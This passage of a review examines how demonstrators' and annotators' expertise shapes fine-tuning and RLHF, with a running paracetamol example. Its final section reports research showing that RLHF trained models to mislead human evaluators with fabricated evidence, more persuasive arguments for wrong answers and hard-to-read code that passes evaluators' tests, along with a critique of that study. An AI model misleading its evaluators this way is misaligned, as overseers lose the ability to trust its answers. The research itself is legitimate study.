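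How Feizi and colleagues used the labels also made a large difference. Models trained on 100,000 instructions that described an element's purpose scored 56.6 on average, compared with 47.5 for models trained on the same number of instructions that described its position relative to other elements. The same team of annotators had labelled the screens for both.

### When every demonstration passes the same check

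A developer can reject demonstrations that end in a wrong answer, but the remaining ones may still differ greatly. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that look up and enter information in simulated medical records. An agent works through a harness, the software that determines what it can see and how it must write its commands. It may identify the correct record and still fail because it uses the harness badly.

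Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on successful demonstrations from two harnesses. For another version, they added 107 "rehearsals" in a third harness, a command-line terminal. A rehearsal's instructions spell out every step, so the demonstrator only has to carry them out. The demonstrator was a fine-tuned copy of the same 4-billion-parameter model in one case and a 32-billion-parameter model in the other. Both followed the same instructions, and the same program checked that they had succeeded.

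The larger model typically finished in four turns and never took more than six. The smaller one typically took 17 turns, and once took 287. The table shows the trained models' success rates as percentages.

| Harness used in the test | No rehearsal | Small demonstrator | Large demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | 63.5 | 52.5 | 70.2 |
| Terminal (rehearsed) | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.7 |
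| Built-in tool calls | 47.1 | 57.0 | 50.4 |
| XML commands (not in training) | 63.9 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

On the benchmark's own harness, the small model's clumsy demonstrations lowered the score by 11 points and the efficient ones raised it by almost 7. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the demonstrated process can affect performance beyond the harness being rehearsed. In the terminal, however, the small model's demonstrations worked better, and averaged over all four harnesses, the two versions are only about 3 points apart. Because there were just 61 test tasks and most scores have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, the results are weak evidence that either demonstrator was better overall.

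A related test shows more clearly why a pass or fail can be a poor measure of a demonstration's value. Lee and colleagues replaced the successful rehearsals with ones that had failed the check. On a set of reasoning puzzles, most of the failed rehearsals used the harness properly and went wrong mainly in the final answer, and the failed set preserved about 80 per cent of the improvement from rehearsal. On the medical records, the failed rehearsals were long, broken sessions and preserved almost none of the improvement.

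The demonstrators in all these tests were models. A person following written steps is unlikely to need 287 turns, so the size of the effects doesn't carry over to people. The experiments still give developers reason to look at how a human demonstrator reached the right result, because a novice who reaches it by chance after many mistakes will pass the same check as an expert. The tests were also about learning to operate software. A wrong final answer may do little harm in a demonstration of how to use a terminal, but in a demonstration about paracetamol the final answer matters most.

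### Weak demonstrators with a reward to correct them

The case for worrying less about the quality of demonstrations comes from a method that combines them with rewards. Huang and colleagues' Prefix-RFT has the model make several attempts at each mathematics problem, one of which continues from the opening part of a demonstration. A program checks every final answer. Training then makes the demonstration's opening more likely if that attempt scores above the group's average, and less likely if it scores below.

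The borrowed part gets shorter on average during training. The model also trains on only a fifth of the words in the borrowed part, those where it was most uncertain about what came next. When Huang and colleagues raised this share to four fifths, the model quickly began to copy the length of the demonstrations instead of getting better at solving the problems.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using demonstrators of three sizes. AIME is a difficult competition for American high-school students.

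| Method and demonstrator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-RFT, 32 billion parameters | 18.1 | 15.3 | 40.6 |
| Prefix-RFT, 7 billion | 18.1 | 15.9 | 40.7 |
| Prefix-RFT, 1.5 billion | 15.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 31.9 |

Using the smallest demonstrator lowered the learner's average score by less than a point. The result was still much better than that of ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, the strongest demonstrator. In this experiment, how training used the demonstrations mattered far more than which demonstrator wrote them. The number of demonstrations mattered somewhat more than the demonstrator's size. With only 450 of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 46,000 demonstrations, the average fell from 41.1 to 37.6.

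Huang and colleagues note that weaker demonstrations lowered scores most on the hardest tests. The AIME scores are consistent with this, but each year's competition has only 30 problems, so both gaps amount to less than one problem. On another set of olympiad problems, the smallest demonstrator led to a higher score than the largest, 46.2 to 43.7.

These demonstrators were all models, and even the smallest was fairly skilled, because DeepSeek had made it by fine-tuning the learner's base model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues also didn't report how plain fine-tuning performs with the weaker demonstrators. So the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can learn safely from people who are bad at a task. It suggests that the demonstrator's skill matters less when a program can check each answer, but no such program exists for most medical or legal advice.

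### Demonstrators who know more than the model

Replacing non-experts with experts may create the opposite problem, in which demonstrations contain facts that the model never learned in pre-training. A pharmacist, for example, might list the exact ingredients of an obscure cold remedy. The model can't connect the list to anything it has already learned, so it may pick up a more general habit of stating precise details whether or not it has any basis for them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 lecture.

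In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on new facts. They first asked the model short factual questions, repeating each one, to find out which it could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized datasets with different shares of new facts.

The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, and the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Training sets that included facts the model got right only some of the time gave better results than sets made up only of facts it knew very well.

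The study supports the claim that training a model on new facts can make it less accurate, at least when the training is long. It is less direct evidence that the model learns a habit of inventing facts, since the set-up required a short answer to every question and left little chance to answer "I don't know". The demonstrations were also only correct answers from a database, without the explanation an expert might add.

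The practical difficulty for a developer is that the expert can't see which facts the model has learned. Reflection AI dealt with this by questioning its own model before deciding which demonstrations should be refusals. A developer could test in the same way whether a model has learned a pharmacist's facts, but the result would apply only to that model.

A demonstrator can also be too far ahead of the model in skill. In a preliminary coding test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on demonstrations from the far stronger GPT-5.4. The smaller model's success rate on one set of programming problems fell from 35.9 to 6.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 61.3 per cent, and Prefix-RFT, using the GPT-5.4 demonstrations, reached 64.0 per cent.

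The paper doesn't explain the collapse. The small model may have copied the form of GPT-5.4's solutions without being able to do the reasoning, or the training settings, taken from the mathematics experiments, may have been poorly suited to the task. Either way, imitating the most capable demonstrator available wasn't enough to make the model a good programmer.

### Including the novice's mistakes

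Experts also rarely get into the kinds of trouble that a learner needs to escape, so their demonstrations seldom show how to escape it. *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data* (Yu, Kaushik and Thompson, 2026) studied this with simulated travellers on a 20-by-20 grid that included hazardous squares. Travellers gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 20 for each step onto a hazardous square and 1 for any other step.

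The expert always took the best route. The novice knew where the goal was but ignored the hazards. In the "interaction" recordings, the novice started alone, and the expert took over once the novice had spent two consecutive moves in hazardous squares. Yu and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to continue these recordings.

Models trained only on the expert's demonstrations avoided hazards well, but they couldn't produce a valid path when a test started on a hazardous square. Models trained on the interactions often could, and some of their paths were the best possible. But these models hadn't learned to avoid hazards, because many of their training recordings began with a novice walking into one.

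Labels fixed much of this problem. Yu and colleagues added a marker wherever a novice or an expert began to act, and at test time they started the model's path with the expert marker. When only 0.5 per cent of the recordings showed an expert acting alone, the model still took the best path around hazards 30 per cent of the time. Without labels, it almost never did at that share, and its success rose in proportion to the share of expert recordings, much as the cross-entropy loss would suggest.

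The labelled models failed completely when the test left out the expert marker, but labelling only some of the recordings made them less dependent on it. Interactions were also better than recordings of novices acting alone, but only when expert recordings made up 5 per cent of the data or less.

Both the expert and the novice here were planning programs, and the novice had a single, consistent blind spot. Human novices make more varied mistakes, and it isn't always possible to tell who is the expert. Still, recording who wrote each demonstration takes little effort. A developer could train the model with these labels and later ask it for expert answers. Yu and colleagues haven't tested this on ordinary language, so it's unclear whether it would work for an assistant.

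### What correct and imperfect demonstrations can guarantee

A model can learn poorly even from a perfect demonstrator. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many correct answers, where the learner sees only one at a time. They show that minimising cross-entropy, which selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail in this setting.

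Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and the learner must choose between two rules for which answers are correct. The true rule accepts 11 answers and the false one accepts 10, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that common answer. If the learner spreads its answers evenly over those a rule accepts, the demonstration has a probability of 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the false one. The learner therefore adopts the false rule and is right only one time in ten, however many demonstrations it gets.

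A more flexible learner could repeat the demonstrated answer, but Joshi and colleagues show that it can still fail on new questions. If the demonstrator always answers "no", the demonstrations fit both a rule that accepts only "no" and a rule that accepts either "yes" or "no". A learner that adopts the second rule may answer "yes" to any new question.

These are worst cases, and a pre-trained model's own strong tendencies may steer it away from them. Maximising probability also works well in the analysis when the demonstrator belongs to a small known set of possible policies. But describing everything people might write is much more complicated than describing what makes an answer correct.

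Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight on each possible rule and gives the answer with the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstration. It also doubles the weight of any rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer, even though the learner never finds out whether its answer was right. With 1,000 possible rules and a demonstrator who is always correct, it makes at most nine mistakes. It has to track every rule, so it isn't a practical replacement for fine-tuning a large model.

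For an imperfect demonstrator, a more general version of the method falls short of the demonstrator's average score by no more than roughly

√(Δ · log|R| ÷ m) + log|R| ÷ m

where |R| is the number of possible rules, m is the number of demonstrations, and Δ is how far the demonstrator falls below the best possible score. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 demonstrations, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is about 0.0007 for a perfect demonstrator. For one who answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, it's about 0.012. The learner might do better than this demonstrator, but the guarantee is only that it will be right about 79 per cent of the time, and more demonstrations of the same quality would raise that figure only towards 80.

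## Do expert and non-expert annotators prefer different answers?

The most direct way to find out whether expertise affects preference labels is to show experts and non-experts the same pairs of answers.

### The same pairs, two groups of annotators

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups of annotators judge the same 209 pairs of answers. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model from 2023, wrote the answers to prompts on general knowledge, logical reasoning, tables and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff annotators who had completed several rounds of annotation training, and the other was outside annotators from the general public. Both groups marked the first answer in each pair as better than, the same as or worse than the second.

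The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of the pairs. They chose opposite winners on only 4.5 per cent, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not.

A reversed label teaches the reward model the wrong order, while a tie gives it little information, and some developers drop ties. A lay annotator might call our two paracetamol answers equally good, which would do less harm than choosing the dangerous one. But Yan and colleagues don't report which group called more ties, or which group was right when they differed. The trained group's expertise was also in annotation, so some of the disagreement may come from familiarity with the company's guidelines rather than better mathematics.

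Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, which staff had picked mainly because the two groups disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the trained group on 64 per cent and the public group on 44 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100, so the groups must have agreed on some pairs. The researchers compare the 64 per cent with the earlier 70 per cent and conclude that AI annotators agree with experts less than human annotators do. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because the 70 per cent comes from all 209 pairs and the 64 per cent from a sample chosen mainly for disagreement.

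MultiPref, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement, could support a much larger test, with about 10,000 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), two people with relevant graduate degrees and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each pair. This allows six comparisons between annotators per pair: one between the two experts, one between the two crowdworkers, and four between an expert and a crowdworker. If expertise changes people's choices, an expert and a crowdworker should agree less often than two experts or two crowdworkers do.

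Zhang and colleagues instead report one figure for all the annotators together, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268. This measure is

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings. A kappa of 0.268 means that the annotators disagreed about 73 per cent as much as they would have by chance. That is a lot of disagreement, but the figure doesn't show whether it follows education. The researchers' classification of disagreements records what a pair of answers differed in, such as length or correctness, and not which annotators took which side. If two pharmacists reject the friendly paracetamol answer and two crowdworkers choose it, the pooled data show the same two–two split as when four people disagree about bullet points. Kaufmann and colleagues' own method, which can use agreement as a sign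 of how strong a preference is, would treat both splits as weak preferences.

### Specialists in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than 40,000 pairs from the chip company NVIDIA. Many of the labels come from specialists, but the specialists and generalists rated different questions. The more than 6,400 annotators could search the web but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

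| Part of the collection | Requirement for annotators | Pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist requirement | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 |

The specialists seem to agree with one another about as well as the generalists do, but Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after filtering the labels. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Like Reflection AI, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, but they also dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If three engineers gave −2, 1 and 2, the researchers would drop the pair, even if the first engineer had found a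 bug that the others missed.

Filtering out pairs with high disagreement can raise kappa a great deal. Zhang and colleagues kept those pairs in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, and got a kappa of 0.389. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the dataset's filtered preference labels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from separate ratings of each answer and the second from direct comparisons. Still, it would be unwise to take a kappa near 0.9 as evidence that experts naturally agree.

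The company managing the annotators may also affect ratings more than the annotators' qualifications do. The standard deviation of the ratings was 2.04 in the general part and 2.06 in the science part, but 1.70 in the multilingual part, where people more often called an answer only slightly better. A firm called Translated supplied the annotators for the multilingual part, and Scale AI supplied those for the other three. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, although easier multilingual questions could also explain the difference.

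### What annotators reward besides correctness

Reward models trained on each part of HelpSteer3 give some idea of what its annotators favored. Wang and colleagues tested these models on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs that separates correctness from style. For ordinary chat questions, the test's designers had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then made a wrong version by inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word. People checked that one version was right and the other wrong. Each version comes in a concise form, a longer form, and a longer form with headings, bold text and lists.

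In the test's "easy" comparisons, the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, while in the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer is. A reward model that responded only to correctness would do equally well on both.

| Labels used for training | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| Code | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| Multilingual | 86.5 | 80.0 |

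The reward model trained on software engineers' labels was the most influenced by style. When the wrong answer looked more impressive, it did barely better than chance. It was not especially good at judging code either. On the coding problems in another test, JudgeBench, it chose the correct program 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for the model trained on generalists' labels and 66.7 per cent for the one trained on science graduates' labels. These scores are consistent with a set of 42 problems; if so, the engineers' model got only two fewer right than the generalists' model. On RM-Bench's coding problems, it beat the generalists' model by 2.4 points.

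Wang and colleagues attribute the poor coding results to their own instructions. They had told the engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. The tests check only whether the code works, and their correct solutions often have few comments. The engineers may have been able to find bugs, but the reward model learned from labels that also reflected their judgements about readability.

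Adding specialists' labels to generalists' labels didn't remove the effect of length. A reward model trained on the general, science and code parts together preferred the correct answer 84.6 per cent of the time when both answers were concise. This fell to 59.8 per cent when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9 per cent when it was longer and formatted. For the multilingual model, the three figures were 84.7, 78.3 and 76.7 per cent. If our bad paracetamol answer had three extra paragraphs and some headings, the first model might well score it above a short warning to check the packet.

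The claim that non-experts reward style and experts reward correctness is therefore too simple. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators as a group prefer longer answers, but length also contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not how confident an answer sounds, so these results do not show whether experts are less swayed by a confident tone.

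Experts may also overlook things that non-experts notice. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user had overheard "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One answer described it as a criticism of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other as a way to show the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A physicist can check both descriptions, but may not notice that a newcomer has never heard of the Copenhagen interpretation. A lay annotator's knowledge is closer to the user's, so she may be the better judge of whether the explanation makes sense. Differences in how much knowledge an answer assumed contributed to 10 per cent of the disagreements in each collection, though the classification doesn't show whether experts favoured the more technical answers.

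### From the labels to the assistant

Even if experts and non-experts choose different answers, the difference affects users only if it changes the reward model and then the assistant. Yan and colleagues compared only the annotators' choices. Researchers could test whether the reward model changes by training one on the MultiPref experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on all four annotators' labels, either kept separate or combined by majority vote.

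HelpSteer3 tests how annotators' labels affect a trained reward model, but only by leaving out whole parts of the collection. A reward model trained on the full collection scored 78.5 per cent on RM-Bench and 68.9 per cent on JudgeBench. Without the generalists' labels, which make up almost half the collection, the scores were 77.2 and 70.3. Leaving out the science graduates' labels gave 77.1 and 70.3, and leaving out the engineers' gave 76.6 and 70.9. No group's labels had a large effect on the overall scores, and removing any of the three groups slightly improved the result on JudgeBench.

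The researchers then used three reward models to train copies of the assistant Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first, labelled "English" in the table, was trained on the general, science and code parts, and the second was the multilingual reward model. The third was an existing model trained on HelpSteer2, whose annotators were US-based crowdworkers. Arena Hard and WildBench are collections of difficult questions from real users.

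| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | WildBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 |

The assistant trained with the English HelpSteer3 reward model did better than the one trained with the HelpSteer2 reward model, and its lead on WildBench was largest in coding. The engineers' labels could explain that lead, but NVIDIA had left coding questions out of HelpSteer2's preference labels, so coding labels from almost anyone might have helped. HelpSteer3 is also more than four times as large as HelpSteer2, and its reward model started from a newer language model.

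The multilingual reward model was the best at recognising correct answers on RM-Bench, but it improved its assistant least. This could be because each assistant was trained on questions from its own reward model's training data, while the tests are largely in English. Language models also graded the assistants' answers. If they share the English reward model's preference for long, formatted text, the table overstates how much the assistant trained with that reward model improved.

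*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a reward model can fail to learn the expert knowledge in its labels. The Meta study collected ratings of 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers from the relevant region, recruited through outside firms, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, general tone, local tone or local facts. Meta also trained one or two expert annotators per language, who gave the others feedback and supplied gold labels for some answers. When testing models, the researchers used the expert's rating where there was one and the average of the other ratings elsewhere.

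The annotators agreed closely with one another, averaging 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure doesn't measure how well they agreed with the experts. A comparison with the experts would also be hard to interpret, because the experts had coached the annotators.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to predict the ratings. On a scale where 100 means perfect prediction of the five grades, its score for tone started at 43.1 and improved by up to 3.8 points. Its score for local facts started at 22.5 and improved by at most 0.6, even though people had agreed as much about local facts as about the other qualities. One question asked what food a late-night stall in the Swedish city of Helsingborg would serve, and what its cultural significance was. A rating can record that one answer was more accurate, but it doesn't give the model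 the facts it needs to judge an answer about another city. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest letting such models search for information.

Whitehouse and colleagues left local facts out when they used the small model as a reward model for an assistant. Human raters in ten languages preferred the trained assistant to the original in 55.7 per cent of comparisons and the original in 35.2 per cent. When the best of the trained judge models compared the two in the same languages, the figures were 69.7 and 9.6 per cent. The labels clearly improved the assistant, though by less than the automatic judge's results suggested. Since the researchers didn't train separate models on the experts' and the other annotators' ratings, the improvement can't be credited to either group.

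### When experts disagree with one another

Before the main data collection, Whitehouse and colleagues tried rating local tone in five languages that members of the team spoke (Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian), but struggled to agree reliably. They then revised the prompts, guidelines and annotation tool. Across these languages, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75 per cent in the pilot to 84 per cent in the final collection, although in Italian it fell from 79 to 71 per cent. The prompts also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of clearer instructions, but they suggest that some disagreement between competent judges comes from the question they have to answer.

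Experts can also agree on the facts and still prefer different answers. Two pharmacists will both know that the sachet may contain paracetamol, but one might want the assistant to state the maximum daily dose, while the other thinks people who see a number are tempted to take exactly that much. Mental-health questions leave even more room for disagreement, because a good answer depends on tone and on a guess about how much danger the person is in. HelpSteer3's agreement figure for science graduates combines many subjects and was calculated after filtering, so a developer can't use it to determine how often clinicians would agree about medical answers. A developer who pays clinicians for labels and then applies the same filter will discard the cases on which the clinicians differ most, and some of those are probably the cases where users most need good advice.

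### Annotators who disagree with themselves

An annotator may also have no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. These people seemed to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

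Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A "non-attitude" reflects no opinion, as when someone gives very different ratings to routine greetings. Annotators form a "constructed preference" on the spot, so a change of wording can alter it. A "measurement artefact" comes from a fault in the task, such as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Only a "genuine preference" stays much the same when researchers repeat the question, reword it or change the order of the answers.

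The researchers looked for inconsistent annotators in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Removing any annotators will reverse some close votes. If four of seven annotators call an answer harmful and a developer removes two of those four, the vote becomes three to two the other way. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so a reward model trained on the original majorities would learn that bias as if it were a human value.

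The finding doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, and inconsistent annotators don't necessarily lack expertise. A lay annotator who always approves of friendly medical answers would pass every consistency test. A doctor might fail one if she has never thought about how blunt an assistant should be with a frightened user. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even well-informed people can lack stable opinions on unfamiliar questions. So a developer can use consistency checks to remove some unreliable labels, but still needs verified answers to find out which annotators know the subject.

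### Three views of what annotators are for

Whether a developer should give an expert's label more weight depends on what the label is for. Coyne describes three views of the annotator's role, in which annotators extend the developer's own judgement, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public.

On the extension view, a good annotator makes the decisions the developer's staff would make, so the developer should test candidates against its own gold labels. The developer can also overrule any annotator who departs from its wishes, even a pharmacist who knows more about the subject. Subject knowledge matters only if it helps the annotator apply the developer's standards.

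On the evidence view, a label gives the developer a reason to change its mind, because the annotator may know something the developer doesn't. If the question is whether the two medicines are safe together, the developer should favour people with relevant knowledge and may exclude everyone else. But labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a joke is offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample, as in an opinion poll, and a comedian's opinion should count no more than anyone else's. Keeping only the majority label would hide how divided the community is, such as a 60–40 split.

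On the authority view, annotators take part in deciding how the assistant should behave, whether or not there is a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single annotator has no authority to do this, but a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Choosing only experts would weaken the group's claim to represent the public. On this view, high agreement isn't a sign of quality, because a representative group should reflect the public's disagreements.

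The three views lead to different readings of the disagreements between Yan and colleagues' two groups. On the extension view, the trained staff's answers are preferable, provided the staff understood what the company wanted. On the evidence view, someone would first have to check the mathematics and logic. On the authority view, the public group would have the stronger claim, but only if it was representative, which hiring from the general public doesn't guarantee.

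The views also conflict over Ghafouri and colleagues' filter. Discounting inconsistent annotators makes sense if labels are evidence about facts, but removing them is harder to justify if labels are more like votes, since citizens don't lose their vote for being undecided. Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that a label with no opinion behind it doesn't represent anybody. That reply is strongest for such non-attitudes, and weaker for people who have reasons but weigh them differently from day to day.

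Coyne recommends splitting the annotation task into separate questions and choosing a suitable view for each. For our cold sufferer, pharmacists could judge whether the answer is medically correct, a representative group of users could judge whether it sounds too alarming, and trained contractors could check it against the developer's rules on medical advice. Developers would have to collect these judgements separately from the start, because nobody can work out later from an overall preference whether the annotator chose the answer for its facts or its tone.

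## What safety failures follow when annotators miss wrong or harmful answers?

An annotator who prefers the friendly paracetamol answer has misjudged one pair of answers, but training can teach the assistant to repeat that mistake to many people who have no reason to doubt it.

### How a missed error spreads

A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it relies on whatever the approved answers have in common. If annotators approve a friendly answer based on the plausible but mistaken assumption that products with different names must be different medicines, the reward model may give higher scores for warmth, a confident tone, or that assumption. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with these features more common, including answers about other drugs.

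Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, measured by the KL divergence. The policy that best balances the score against the penalty is

new probability = old probability × exp(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

where β is the weight of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant initially gives the cold sufferer a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, an obvious error 30 per cent of the time and a convincing error 10 per cent of the time. Annotators always catch the obvious error, so the reward model scores it −1 and the correct answer 1. The table shows how often the assistant gives each answer after training, in per cent.

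| Score of the convincing error | β | Correct | Convincing error | Obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.0 (annotators can't tell it from the correct answer) | 0.5 | 85 | 14 | 1 |
| 1.5 (annotators prefer it) | 0.5 | 68 | 31 | 1 |
| 1.5 (annotators prefer it) | 0.25 | 45 | 55 | 0 |

If annotators merely can't tell convincing errors from correct answers, training still makes the assistant more accurate, but about 95 per cent of its remaining errors are convincing, up from 25 per cent. If annotators prefer convincing errors, such errors become three times as common, and halving the penalty makes the assistant wrong more often than right. In every case, the annotators would see steady improvement because they approve of more and more answers.

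### A test with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe their work as the first systematic study of this problem. Earlier experiments, such as those with frozen reward models in Atari games, had mostly shown learners exploiting an automatic score. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF would also make people more likely to miss wrong answers.

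In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program that passed a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. These tests provided the gold labels for the programs. For the reading questions, the gold labels came from the verdicts of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

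The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other was a general reward model trained on preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate the evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

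Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. The researchers had already removed careless candidates, and they paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

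| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two-test rule | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The rate of false approvals rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in reading and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent in programming. The abstract reports these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but those are percentage points. The relative increases are 59 and 62 per cent. In the reading task with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

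The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after RLHF as before, with readers using their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spending slightly longer on the later programs. But the model's arguments for wrong answers had improved. Before RLHF, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

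The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

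When Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold labels as the reward, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage. They didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Their evaluators were fairly skilled but had too little time, so the study doesn't show how much worse novices would do or how much specialists would help.

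### Did the set-up cause the result?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the finding. They had wanted to build on the experiment, and noticed that their trained copies of the reading model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 86 to 89 per cent did not. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer, and the trained model could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

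Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended partly on the older model or how the researchers had prompted it.

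This is a serious objection to the reading result, but it doesn't fully answer the question about human judges. Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators and reran only one of the three settings, which wasn't the one that produced the 24.1-point figure. At 72 per cent accuracy, 28 per cent of answers are still wrong, and those answers could have become more convincing. In the paracetamol calculation, accuracy rose from 60 to 85 per cent while nearly all the remaining errors became hard to catch.

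The programming result has held up better, but only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant. The study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, though Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

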